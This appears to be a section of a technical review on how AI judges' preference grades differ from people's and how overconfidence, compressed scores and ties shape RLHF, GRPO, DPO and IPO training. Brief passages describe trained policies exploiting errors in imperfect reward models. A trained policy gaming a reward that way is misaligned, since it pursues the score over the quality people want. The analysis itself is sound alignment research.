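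| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Overall (0.7 accuracy, 0.3 warmth) | Overall (0.3 accuracy, 0.7 warmth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

No increasing function turns one set of overall grades into the other, and both graders would give the same grades again. If w is the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on warmth, a grader prefers A when

9w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 9(1 − w),

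which is true when w is above 6/11, or about 0.55.

This makes the disagreement predictable. In another pair, C scores 7 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, and D scores 5 and 8. By the same calculation, a grader prefers C when w is above 0.6. The grader with a weight of 0.7 should pick A and C, and the one with 0.3 should pick B and D. Somebody who picks A and D probably has a weight between 0.55 and 0.6. All graders should agree when one response is better on both qualities.

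Differences in weights can also produce a 60/40 split without any noise, if 60 out of 100 people have a weight above 0.55 and the rest have one below it. A judge with a weight of 0.7 would pick A every time, so a 0.99 probability of picking A would be accurate for the judge but far too high for the public. The split between 21 models and seven people over a warm response and a direct one looks similar.

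With many graded pairs, researchers can estimate the weights with a logistic regression:

P(picks A) = σ(β₁ × difference in accuracy + β₂ × difference in warmth)

The ratio of β₁ to β₂ gives the grader's relative weights, while the overall size of the two coefficients measures how consistently the grader applies them. Doubling both coefficients leaves the relative weights unchanged but makes the choices less random. The regression can therefore distinguish a grader with unusual weights from a noisy grader with ordinary weights.

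Estimating how much weight a judge gives to accuracy and warmth requires enough pairs of responses in which the two conflict. If the more accurate response is nearly always the warmer one too, many different weights fit the data equally well. The grades for accuracy and warmth should also come from separate prompts, because otherwise the judge's overall opinion could influence them.

A weighted sum may also describe models better than people. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026) describes a study of over 43,000 simulated decisions and about a thousand human participants. In the study, models scored competence, integrity and kindness almost separately, while people blended them into a general impression. The participants judged people such as babysitters and borrowers, not chatbot responses. But if people grade responses in the same way, a regression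 could show a difference in weights when the difference is actually in how people and models combine qualities.

### Discretion in applying principles

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) estimated priorities without numerical grades for each quality. They borrowed the idea of discretion from legal theory, where courts have some latitude when principles conflict or don't settle a case. Graders have similar latitude when a developer asks them which response is "better" or "safer".

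The researchers used two sets of human preferences: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH for short) and PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU). They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered public views on how a chatbot should behave. For each pair of responses and each principle, GPT-4o decided which response followed the principle better, or that neither clearly did. There were three possible results:

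- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either response.

In one example, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One response asks whether it would help to understand how belief in God could be good for the friend. The other asks how the user wants to persuade them. The principles "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favour the first response, while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favour the second. The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second.

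Conflicts occurred in about 15–20% of pairs. For any two principles, the researchers counted how often an annotator sided with each when they conflicted. They then gave every principle c a priority w_c, chosen so that

P(annotator sides with c over c′) ≈ σ(w_c − w_c′).

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with players in place of principles. If an annotator sides with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in 80% of the cases where the two conflict, the results for that pair alone suggest that their priorities differ by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The researchers fit all the priorities together and give more influence to principles that conflict often.

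The *discretion discrepancy* between two annotators is a distance between their rankings of principles. Ignoring ties, it is

discrepancy = pairs of principles ranked in opposite orders / all pairs of principles.

Suppose one annotator ranks harm avoidance first, accuracy second and helpfulness third, and another swaps the first two. They order one of the three pairs differently, so the discrepancy is 33%. Identical rankings give 0%, reversed rankings give 100%, and unrelated rankings give about 50%. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 35% means about 74 pairs are in opposite orders.

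The table compares each annotator with people's general preference labels, which are the only human labels for HH. It also shows how often each annotator chose against a consensus of the principles.

| Annotator | Chose against a consensus (HH / PKU) | Discrepancy from people (HH / PKU) |
|---|---|---|
| People, general preference | 28.9 / 14.4% | 0 / 0% |
| People, asked about helpfulness | – / 20.0% | – / 25.6% |
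| People, asked about safety | – / 14.0% | – / 32.1% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset (Llama 3 8B) | 21.8 / 13.6% | 14.3 / 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 / 0.9% | 35.1 / 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 / 6.9% | 36.6 / 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 / 7.7% | 52.8 / 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B as a judge, before RLHF | 66.1 / 48.2% | 69.0 / 51.3% |

The two measures are most useful together. On HH, DeepSeek's ranking of principles was no closer to people's than an unrelated ranking would be. But it chose against a consensus only 15.6% of the time, so it could evidently tell the responses apart, and its different ranking more likely reflects different priorities than faulty judgment. Llama 3 8B chose against the consensus in 66.1% of cases, compared with about 50% for a coin flip, so its priorities are weak evidence of any sensible standard.

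Changing the question people are asked can apparently shift their priorities as much as replacing them with a model. On PKU, people's safety labels were further from the general labels (32.1%) than any of the three commercial models were. The standard errors are about three to four points, so the difference is clear for DeepSeek but could be chance for GPT-4o.

This affects the HH results too. The models answered the question "Which response is better?", while the human labels came from a part of the dataset about avoiding harm. People ranked rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty highest, and gave helpfulness a low priority. The commercial models mostly ranked support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest. Some of the discrepancy could disappear if the models and people answered the same question. Buyl and colleagues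 suggest something similar for DeepSeek, which was much closer to people on PKU, where the general labels reflected helpfulness more than safety.

The researchers call a choice against a consensus "arbitrary", which seems too strong. A consensus can consist of one principle that favors an option while the other 20 favor neither, and an annotator might have a good reason that isn't on the list. GPT-4o also decided what each principle implied. The researchers acknowledge that this largely explains why GPT-4o hardly ever chose against a consensus. Some of the people's "arbitrary" choices may therefore reflect a different reading of the principles.

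The discrepancy is an imperfect measure of weights. It counts a swap between two nearly equal priorities the same as a swap between very unequal ones. It also leaves out how much better a response is on each principle. A grader who gives accuracy and warmth equal weight will choose the more accurate response over the warmer one more often if the differences in accuracy tend to be larger. Noise alone would also produce some discrepancy. The study doesn't compare two groups of people who answered the same question, but its reward models offer a rough benchmark. Even those the researchers trained on the human labels had discrepancies of 14% to 21%, so part of GPT-4o's 35.1% may be estimation error.

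### Recovering principles from grades

Buyl and colleagues started with a list of principles, but other researchers have tried to infer the principles from the choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis et al. have a language model look at pairs of responses and suggest principles that could explain which one the annotator preferred. The method condenses these into a short list, or "constitution", then measures how well the list explains the choices by testing how accurately a language model can use it to predict them. Running the method on people's choices and on a judge's could suggest where their standards differ. In *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) combines this method with Feedback Forensics, a toolkit for measuring which personality traits a set of human or AI grades encourages.

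The recovered principles may not be the ones graders used. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the approach with six models on three datasets of preferences between chatbot responses. Principles recovered with the original method predicted 64.5% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A refined version, which discarded weak principles and rewrote borderline ones, reached 65.5%. Noise and disagreement among people limit how high this figure can go, and nobody knows how close 65% is to that limit.

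Different lists of principles also predicted the choices about equally well. For example, if the longer response in every pair is also the more detailed one, "prefer detail" and "prefer length" fit the choices equally well, although people might endorse the first and reject the second. No analysis of those choices can tell the two principles apart. Researchers would have to edit the responses so that length and detail vary independently.

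Even a fixed list of principles leaves a lot undecided, because it doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole list with a simple rule that chose the response favoured by most of the applicable principles. The two agreed only 73.4% of the time with the original principles and 78.4% with the refined ones. The model predicted more accurately than the rule with the original principles (64.5% to 60.7%), but its advantage nearly vanished with the refined ones (65.5% to 64.6%). Some of its accuracy with the original principles probably came from its own weighting of them rather than from the list.

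Models also read individual principles differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. Repeat runs of the same model agreed 80.5% of the time. If a model has a fixed reading of every principle but votes against that reading at random 11% of the time, two of its runs will agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). For two such models to agree only 73% of the time, their fixed readings would have to differ on about 12% of votes. Most, but not all, of the disagreement between models could therefore be noise.

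### Showing people the judge's reasons

An early study asked people directly what they thought of a judge's reasons. In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed people the judgement of GPT-4, then the leading judge, when it differed from their own. People found GPT-4's judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

If everyone who was willing to switch also found the judgement reasonable, then in about 41% of cases people found GPT-4's judgement reasonable but kept their own preference. We would expect this if people and GPT-4 weighed the same criteria differently. The 34% of cases in which people were willing to switch are harder to interpret. GPT-4 may have pointed out errors that people had missed, or people may have had weak preferences that any fluent argument could change. A useful control would show some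 people an equally fluent argument for the response they had already chosen, and others an argument for a response that GPT-4 had rejected. Without such a control, the study shows that people who disagreed with GPT-4 often found its judgements acceptable, but not that the judgements were right.

### Does lower agreement mean better judgement?

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* argues that if AI judges agree because they all rely on the same superficial cues, making them think harder should reduce their agreement. Reliance on these cues could explain why judges share something that people don't. In the paper's experiment, three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded responses by 32 models to 100 writing tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the judges' rankings of the models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. On individual responses, the average correlation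 between two judges was 0.72.

The researchers then tried a procedure that made each judge do four things:

1. Set out what it knew about the task, such as the conventions of the genre.
2. List biases that might affect its grades, such as a preference for polished formatting.
3. Write a rubric with five criteria specific to the task.
4. Grade the response on each criterion, citing evidence from the text.

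The average correlation between judges fell from 0.643 to 0.426 on responses by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.667 to 0.529 on responses by Qwen3-235B. The researchers conclude that much of the original agreement was an "illusion" based on formatting, fluency and confident tone.

But each judge had written its own rubric, so the judges were no longer grading the same things. In a separate set of comparisons, independent rubrics gave an average correlation of about 0.24. When the judges used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own scoring criteria, the average rose to about 0.62. The claim that a shared structure restores 62% of agreement comes from this increase of about 0.38, which is about 62% of 0.62.

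The researchers treat this part of the agreement as an artefact, but a shared rubric can also clarify what the judges are supposed to measure. Two doctors will agree more if both measure blood pressure than if one measures blood pressure and the other weight, and their agreement in the first case is real.

Another result counts more directly against the researchers' conclusion. When Claude wrote a knowledge-based rubric and the other two judges both used it, their correlation was 0.606 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.649 for Qwen3-235B, nearly as high as the original averages. This comparison covers only one pair of judges, but it suggests that agreement fell mainly because the judges used different rubrics, not because they had more knowledge to work with.

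The researchers also report that agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing but fell by 0.06 in literature. They argue that noise would have reduced agreement in every field, and that experts share standards in some fields but not others. This is plausible, but each field had only 12 to 19 tasks. With 16 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.2, so these changes could be mostly noise. The changes in finance and politics were between those extremes, so agreement fell by no more than 0.06 in any of the five named fields, yet overall it fell by about 0.18 at the same temperature setting. This is possible because an overall correlation also depends on differences between fields, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

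Nor does the lower agreement on responses by better models show that judges relied on superficial cues. If two judges measure the same quality with independent noise, their correlation is

r = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the noise in each judge's grades has a variance of 1, reducing the variance of quality from 4 to 2 lowers the correlation between two judges' grades from 0.80 to 0.67. Weak models produce a mixture of decent and incoherent text, so judges could agree more about their responses than about those of strong models, even if they graded both in the same way.

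Some of the disagreement may come from judges using the scale differently. GPT-5.1 gave a patent document 3.2 out of 10 but described its quality as slightly above medium. The instructions defined 5 as adequate, so GPT-5.1 may have graded that document out of 5. If it switched scales between tasks, its correlation with the other judges would fall even where they rated quality the same way.

The individual cases are better evidence that judges can agree on a mistake. In the study's main example, Gemini and Claude first gave 9.9 and 9.3 to a pitch for a Chinese education company. After the four-step procedure, Claude lowered its grade to 6.5 because the financial projections contradicted each other and the pitch ignored a 2021 policy that banned for-profit school tutoring. GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. Anyone can check whether the figures contradict each other. It is less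 clear whether the policy applies, because the study's excerpt describes a tutoring company, while the comments from Claude and GPT-5.1 describe one that offers vocational education.

These cases show that high agreement doesn't guarantee good judgement, but lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since judges that graded at random would agree even less. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human grades and so can't say which procedure is more accurate. A stronger test would be to plant factual errors in good responses and check whether the new procedure lowers the grades of the altered responses more than the old one does, without also lowering the grades of the originals.

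In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained two versions of Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without first fitting a separate reward model. One version learned from the judges' original preferences and the other from preferences produced by the four-step procedure. What the researchers call "true quality" peaked at step 400 and then declined with the original preferences, but held up until step 1,200 with the new ones.

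This could mean the new preferences were harder to exploit. But a later peak isn't necessarily higher, and a model that learns more slowly from noisier preferences might also peak later. The study doesn't explain how it measured true quality, but it had no human grades, so the measure was presumably automated. If that measure resembled the four-step procedure, it would favour the model trained on that procedure's preferences. The experiment also used only one small model and a subset of the tasks, so it is weak evidence that the lower agreement came with better grades.

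## How the shape of the grades enters the trained model

A judge's grades change a policy only through a training algorithm, and every algorithm ignores some features of the grades and magnifies others. If developers train on the judge's choices between pairs of responses, the judge's certainty can matter a great deal, while the spread of its scores is irrelevant. Certainty is largely irrelevant if they use the scores directly as rewards, but the spread can then matter a great deal.

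### From a label to a reward gap

The rule that a grader picks A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)) is called the *Bradley–Terry model*. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). With a soft label p, the slope of the reward model's loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means σ(d) = p, or

d = log(p / (1 − p)).

In the 60/40 example, a label of 0.6 gives a gap of 0.41. The judge's label of 0.99 gives a gap of 4.60, about eleven times as large, although both labels favour the same response.

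The formula is steepest near certainty. Raising a label from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the reward gap, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91, and a label of 1 would require an infinite gap. A judge's near-certainty often reflects the one explanation it happened to write, so the largest reward gaps can come from some of its least reliable probabilities.

Hard labels remove the difference between people and the judge if the developer records only the majority's choice, since both favour A. But if all 100 people contribute their own choices, the data contain 60 labels for A and 40 for B, and the average loss is the same as for a soft label of 0.6. Even with one person per pair, a reward model that sees many similar pairs can learn that people split on them. A judge that picks A every time provides no labels for B, so its hard labels contain no record of this disagreement.

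### From a reward gap to a policy

The reinforcement learning step usually balances the reward against distance from the *reference policy*, which is the model before this stage of training. If π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y to a given prompt, and π_ref(y) is the reference's probability, the goal is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference, and β sets how heavily it counts. To find the best policy, divide everything by β and combine the two sums:

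Σ π(y) log(π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / π(y)).

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The combined sum then equals log Z minus the KL divergence between π and π*. Z doesn't depend on π, so the sum is largest when the divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give this proof in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

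For two responses, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × e^(d/β).

If the reference is equally likely to write A and B, the optimal policy's share of A depends on the label and β as follows.

| β | Share of A with a label of 0.6 | Share of A with a label of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 51% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the label. At β = 0.1, it writes A nearly every time even with an accurate human label, so the judge's overconfidence barely matters for this pair. It matters more when the reference favors B. If the reference writes B 99 times as often as A, the policy at β = 0.1 writes A 37% of the time with the human label and practically always with the judge's.

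Raising β corrects the judge's grades only if the judge exaggerates every gap by the same factor. In the top row, multiplying β by 11.3 turns the judge's 0.99 into a 60% share. But if the judge also gives 0.99 to a pair that people split 90/10, the higher β produces a 60% share there too, which is far too low.

### Scores used directly as rewards

The same formula applies when the judge's scores are the rewards. Adding a constant c to every grade multiplies the numerator and denominator of π* by e^(c/β), which cancels. A judge that grades every response one point higher than people do therefore produces the same optimal policy. The difference can also vary between prompts, as long as it is the same for all responses to a given prompt. Multiplying every grade by a has the same effect as dividing β by a.

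Suppose people grade three responses 2, 5 and 8, and the judge grades them 6, 7 and 8. The reference model is equally likely to write each response, and β = 1. The table shows the outcome for both graders and for two other judges whose grades contain ties. The last column relates to an algorithm described below.

| Grades | Optimal probabilities | Response with the top grade | Standardised grades |
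|---|---|---|---|
| People: 2, 5, 8 | 0.002, 0.047, 0.950 | Third | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Judge: 6, 7, 8 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | Third | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Judge with one tie: 7, 8, 8 | 0.155, 0.422, 0.422 | Second or third | −1.41, 0.71, 0.71 |
| Judge with all tied: 8, 8, 8 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Any | 0, 0, 0 |

The judge that gives 6, 7 and 8 ranks the responses as people do, but the policy trained on its grades writes the worst response 9% of the time, about 38 times as often as the policy trained on human grades. The gaps between the judge's grades are a third the size of the gaps between people's, so a developer can remove the difference between the policies completely by lowering β to 1/3.

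Changing β cannot separate responses that have the same grade. If three responses are graded 7, 8 and 8, lowering β makes the worst one rarer, but the other two stay equally likely. If all three are graded 8, the optimal policy is the reference policy.

A judge can also keep the right order but space the grades differently than people do. Grades of 2, 7 and 8 give probabilities of 0.002, 0.268 and 0.730. Changing β scales both gaps by the same factor, so it can't restore people's equal spacing. A developer would have to rescale the grades with a curve fitted to some human grades.

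### Algorithms that use ranks or standardised grades

*Best-of-n* selection generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest grade, to show a user or use as a training example. The choice depends only on the ranking, so compressing the grades makes no difference unless it creates ties. Best-of-n selects the third response whether it uses people's grades or the judge's 6, 7 and 8.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is the standard algorithm for training language models to reason, according to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm standardises their rewards:

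advantage of response i = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The grades 2, 5, 8 and 6, 7, 8 give identical advantages, so the judge's leniency and compression both disappear from the advantages. GRPO also corrects compression that varies between prompts, which a single β can't do.

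Ties still affect training. With grades of 7, 8 and 8, the middle response gets the same upward push as the best one, whereas people's grades would have given it no push. When all the grades are equal, every advantage is zero, so the group's rewards contribute no learning signal.

This can waste a lot of training. If a judge independently gave 93% of chatbot responses an 8, as DeepSeek-V3 did with papers, all eight responses in a group would get an 8 about 56% of the time (0.93⁸). Leniency is therefore harmless only until good and excellent responses both reach the top of the scale and tie.

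Standardising can also magnify noise, because grades of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 produce the same advantages as 2, 5 and 8. If a developer uses the judge's probability-weighted mean, exact ties are rare, but a group whose grades differ only because of random variation in the judge influences training as much as a group with real differences.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes two variants that handle the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. Without the division, people's grades give advantages of −3, 0 and 3 and the judge's give −1, 0 and 1, so the judge's compression carries over into the advantages. The same paper argues that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. If a fraction q of responses pass, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)),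 which is 0.5 when half pass and 0.22 when a lenient checker passes 95%.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues for keeping the division because it adapts the step size to each prompt, and reports more stable training on synthetic tasks and school maths problems. Those experiments don't test judges whose grades are noisy and fall in a narrow range, where the division could do more harm.

### Certain labels in direct preference optimisation

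Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided the need for a separate reward model by rearranging the formula for π* to express the reward through the policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the gap. Putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference:

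−log σ(β log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))),

where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost.

With a soft label p, this loss is lowest when the policy's odds of writing A over B are (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) times the reference's. At β = 0.1, that factor is about 58 for a label of 0.6 and about 10²⁰ for 0.99. For a label of 1, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the losing response's probability approaches zero, however large β is.

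Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticise DPO because the penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference weakens as preferences approach certainty. Small samples make this worse, since they can make a divided preference look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A and a dataset contains three of their choices, all three will favour A about 51% of the time.

Training with a separate reward model has the same problem in theory, because fitting a label of 1 exactly would require an infinite reward gap. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and the gaps stay finite. DPO lacks this protection, though stopping training early can partly replace it.

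Training on hard labels from a single judge is especially prone to this problem. Human labels on similar pairs often contradict one another, which gives the loss a finite minimum if the policy generalises across those pairs. A consistent judge produces few such contradictions, so using it for DPO removes one of the constraints on the policy, even though its consistency looks like an advantage when developers evaluate it.

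Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning. The optimal policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from a comparison policy. Suppose this policy writes A and B equally often, and a response has a 50% chance against itself. Then w(A) = (0.5 + p)/2, and the difference between w(A) and w(B) is p − 0.5, which can never exceed 0.5. With an even reference and β = 1, the two methods give these shares of A:

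| Label | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 62% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |

IPO nearly eliminates the difference between 0.99 and 1 but only reduces the difference between 0.6 and 0.99. The judge's gap is still 4.9 times as large as people's, compared with 11.3 times under DPO. IPO therefore protects better against infinite gaps than against ordinary overconfidence.

The original paper's evidence for IPO comes from toy problems. In one, the data contained a single comparison for each pair of three possible responses, and one response beat both others. DPO put all its probability on that response at every value of β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. The researchers left experiments on language models to future work.

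IPO also has limits. For every labelled pair, its loss is lowest when the policy raises the winner's log-odds by a fixed margin of 1/(2β) over the reference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this margin may be too small. At β = 0.1 it is 5, so if the reference gives the loser more than about 148 times the winner's probability, a perfectly trained policy still favours the loser. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that both losses control only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both responses could become a thousand times less likely without changing the loss.

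### Many raters behind one score

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response a single score, even when its labels come from people who want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed.

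With hidden context, the model provably ranks responses by *Borda count*, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives, assuming unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs. For each pair, the slope of the loss is σ(d) − p, the predicted win probability minus the actual one, where d is the difference in scores. At the minimum, the slopes for each response sum to zero (ignoring a small regularisation term), so its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

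An overconfident judge can therefore change the ranking of responses as well as the gaps between them. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40 people rank them B, C, A, and a judge picks the majority's choice in each pair with probability 0.99.

| Source of labels | Average win rate of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people's choices | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
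| Judge | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The human labels put B first and the judge's labels put A first, even though the judge agrees with the majority on every pair. Best-of-n selection would therefore choose different responses with the two reward models. Neither choice is obviously right, because a majority prefers A to each alternative, but 40 people put A last and nobody puts B last.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 people who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.40 and A would win with 0.60.

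The count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information low. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to the rest, its average benefit is 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of comparisons.

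The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. But no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't record how strong the preference is. Scores could help, although they would also give more influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous.

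The Borda result also casts doubt on one of the IPO paper's examples, in which one of four responses beats each of the other three 75% of the time. A second response beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO favours the second response at β = 0.1, and they attribute this to its 99% win rate against one rival. But its average win rate is only about 50%, so DPO with evenly sampled pairs and enough training should favour the first. The reported result may depend on how the experiment sampled pairs or how long it ran.

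Siththaranjan and colleagues try to keep some of the lost information by training reward models that give each response a distribution of scores. They tested these models on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A standard model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

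The new models detected the conflict without information about which labels were for helpfulness and which were for harmlessness. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variance in scores with the helpfulness labels alone, 77% with the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with the two mixed. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions penalised those on which the two goals clashed. With the other version, this ranking cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%, two points below the standard model.

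This approach needs labels that reflect disagreement. If one judge resolves every clash between helpfulness and harmlessness the same way, its labels look consistent, and a distribution fitted to them can't reflect how people would have disagreed.

### Preference collapse

A policy trained on perfect labels may still fail to reflect how divided people were. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where 51% of people prefer one response. A policy that maximises reward with no penalty will produce that response every time.

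The usual KL penalty prevents this but biases the policy toward the reference model. At β = 1, the policy's odds are the reward model's odds multiplied by the reference model's. If the reward model correctly learns a 60/40 preference for A, and the reference model produces A nine times as often as B, the policy's share of A is 93%. If the reference model produces B nine times as often, the share is 14%. The policy matches the 60% only when the reference model is evenly split between A and B. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias.

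Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the reference model puts nearly all its probability on one response and the trained policy does too, however large the minority that prefers the other. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, one response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability under the reference model. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

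That explanation also makes the finding less alarming. A long response may be improbable word for word even if the policy often expresses the same opinion, because that opinion can be worded in many ways. The probability of two exact texts doesn't measure how often the policy expresses a minority view in any wording, which is what matters for those views.

The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with −log π(y), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more responses. The optimum becomes

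π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)),

so the odds between any two responses match the reward model's. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, no other penalty achieves this. They want it only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion.

Applied directly, the method made OPT-1.3B write nonsense, because the penalty spread probability over all possible strings of tokens, most of which are meaningless. Its *perplexity*, which tends to be low for fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. The researchers therefore applied the new penalty only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

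These figures measure agreement with the reward model, which is only as accurate as its labels. If the reward model learned from a judge that A is preferred to B with probability 0.99, a policy that matched it perfectly would write B only 1% of the time when it wrote one of the two, even though 40% of people prefer B.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

The optimal policy is where training would end if it ran long enough, but developers usually stop well before that. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how quickly the policy improves along the way. Their main quantity is *reward variance*, the variance of the rewards across the responses that the policy is likely to write to one prompt. Let V be its average over all training prompts. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional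 to

V^(−1/3).

If the responses a model is likely to give all get similar rewards, the gradient that drives training is small. The proof also shows that the gradient can't grow quickly. The bound applies to both the reward used in training and the true reward it stands for.

In the worked example, the variance is 6 for people's grades and 2/3 for the judge's, a ratio of nine, so the minimum time is about 2.1 (9^(1/3)) times as long with the judge's grades. This is a lower bound that leaves out several constants, so it doesn't predict the actual delay.

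A second theorem shows that a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly. It covers a simplified policy with an independent parameter for each response. For any such starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly but trains the policy arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains it fast, because it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others. With best-of-n, by contrast, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal.

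Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing reward model, instead of people, as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards of responses while keeping the responses in the same order. All rewards were on a common scale.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
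|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 58.7 to 66.0% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the policy exploited errors in those rewards.

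After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the experiment's design, because the two perfectly accurate rewards also had the lowest variance. Among the five trained models, accuracy and variance rose together, so their results alone can't separate the effects of the two. The squeezed reward provides cleaner evidence because it differs from the true reward only in the size of its gaps.

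More variance isn't always better, either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own reward the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise as much. A developer who stretches a judge's grades without improving its ranking would probably see a similar gap.

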